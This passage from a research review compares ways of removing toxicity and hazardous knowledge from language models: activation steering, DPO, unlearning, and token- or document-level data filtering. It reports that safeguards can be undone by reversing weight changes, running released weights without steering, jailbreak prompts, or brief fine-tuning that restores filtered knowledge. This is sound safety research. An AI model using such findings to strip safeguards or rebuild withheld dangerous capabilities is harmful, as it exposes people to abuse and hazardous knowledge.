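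Lee and colleagues also tried steering the original model by subtracting the classifier's toxic direction from the activations in the last layer. This lowered the toxicity score to 0.245, with about the same effect on fluency as preference training. In this small model, preference training removed only slightly more toxicity than steering did, and someone who knew which weights to change could undo it almost as easily as they could turn off steering. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small because DPO penalizes moving away from the original model, so other training methods might leave less of the original toxicity in the weights.

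A method made for removing knowledge doesn't automatically work on toxicity. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, first tried a variant of RMU, which lowered toxicity by only 2–3% in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found that the direction in the activations that marks toxic text changes from layer to layer, so changing the activations at one layer misses most of it. When they trained nine layers to remove each layer's own toxic direction, toxicity fell by 6–24%. But removing hazardous knowledge was also difficult in two of their four models. The results show that the two tasks need different methods, but they don't show that toxicity is always harder to remove.

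Leaving toxic text out of the training data also has a modest effect. In one experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a filter removed the most toxic 9% of a large text collection. The model's toxicity score fell from 88.9 to 83.3 on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and from 44.4 to 39.9 on non-toxic ones. The model also became slightly worse at recognising toxic text, which matters to a developer who wants to use it for moderation.

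### Toxic training data can make steering easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data rather than removing it. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on the same clean web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity at 30 places in the network.

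One proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than separate directions to represent them. A rare concept has to share a direction with others, so steering away from it also damages the others. If the model is trained on more toxic text, toxicity gets a clearer direction of its own. In support of this, simple classifiers recognised toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan data.

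The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% toxic. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about minority groups. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
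| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The same steering strength raises prediction loss more in the model trained on toxic text, so the fair comparison is between rows with similar loss. With weak steering, that model was less toxic on both tests. At a loss of about 2.85, it was much less toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. Training on toxic text therefore helped, but less than a comparison at equal steering strength suggests. It also helped with DPO, which lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0 for the model trained on 10% toxic text and to 29.7 for the other.

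Raising the share of toxic data above 10% made steering less effective again. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with automatically optimised jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on toxic text and 46% against the one trained without it. With 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

These results give a host a reason to leave some toxic text in the training data and steer the model afterwards. The same approach can backfire when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model without the steering gets a toxicity score of 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31.2. Building the correction into the weights with DPO would protect people who use the model as released, but Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that others might be able to reverse it.

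### Why might facts be harder to rebuild than a style?

This is probably because a writing style is made of parts found throughout ordinary text. Someone can write a cruel insult using only words from a children's book. A model trained on filtered text still learns those words, along with how people compare things, express dislike and describe a person's faults. To become abusive, it only has to learn to combine them. By contrast, novels and news reports don't imply which mutation changes a particular virus, so an attacker has to supply that fact or hope the model can infer it from other biology.

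Experiments on medicine fit this explanation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and hid individual medical words and phrases during training. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The effect grew with model size, so general training on other subjects did not make up for the hidden medical text.

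Removing whole documents was much less effective, with a factor of about 30 instead of 7,000. This may be because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A filter that keeps a page because most of it is harmless may let through a harmful sentence.

But a model that knows less at release isn't always harder to teach. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge during training, suppressing individual words did less damage to the model's other knowledge, but suppressing whole documents made medicine harder to bring back by fine-tuning. One would expect this from the October theorem, since what a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties.

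Filtered models also seem to need far less fine-tuning to learn the style of medical papers than to learn biological facts. This fits the explanation, but the comparison is between Glarou and Jaggi's tests and those in Deep Ignorance, which differ in many other ways.

The protein models fit this explanation less well. Viral proteins are a specialised subject, but fine-tuning quickly restored what filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their largest models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered model initially scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one, and 0.063 below after both had trained on the same mixture of viral and non-viral measurements. When the team first retrained the filtered model on the withheld proteins, no measurable gap remained.

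If general knowledge of proteins is most of what a model needs for viral ones, then the effectiveness of removal probably depends on how much of the removed material the model can work out from what is left, rather than on how specialised that material is. This would also explain why filtering a narrow scientific topic achieves less than filtering a whole field, since the neighbouring topics stay in the training data. A random code is the hardest to work out and rudeness the easiest. Laboratory methods are probably somewhere in between, because some steps follow from general principles and others are known only to people who have tried them.

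If this is right, removal could become less effective as models get better at reasoning, because a stronger model can infer more from the same text. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that has passed a filter for harmful content.

One serious weakness in the comparison between toxicity and facts is that part of the difference may come from the removal method rather than the kind of harm. Much of the evidence that toxicity returns easily comes from models that had already learned it, while the best evidence that facts stay absent comes from models that never saw them. Hazardous knowledge also returns within tens of fine-tuning steps when a developer removes it after training. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would filter toxic text out of one model's training data and a scientific field out of another's,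 then give both models the same amount of fine-tuning on what they had missed.
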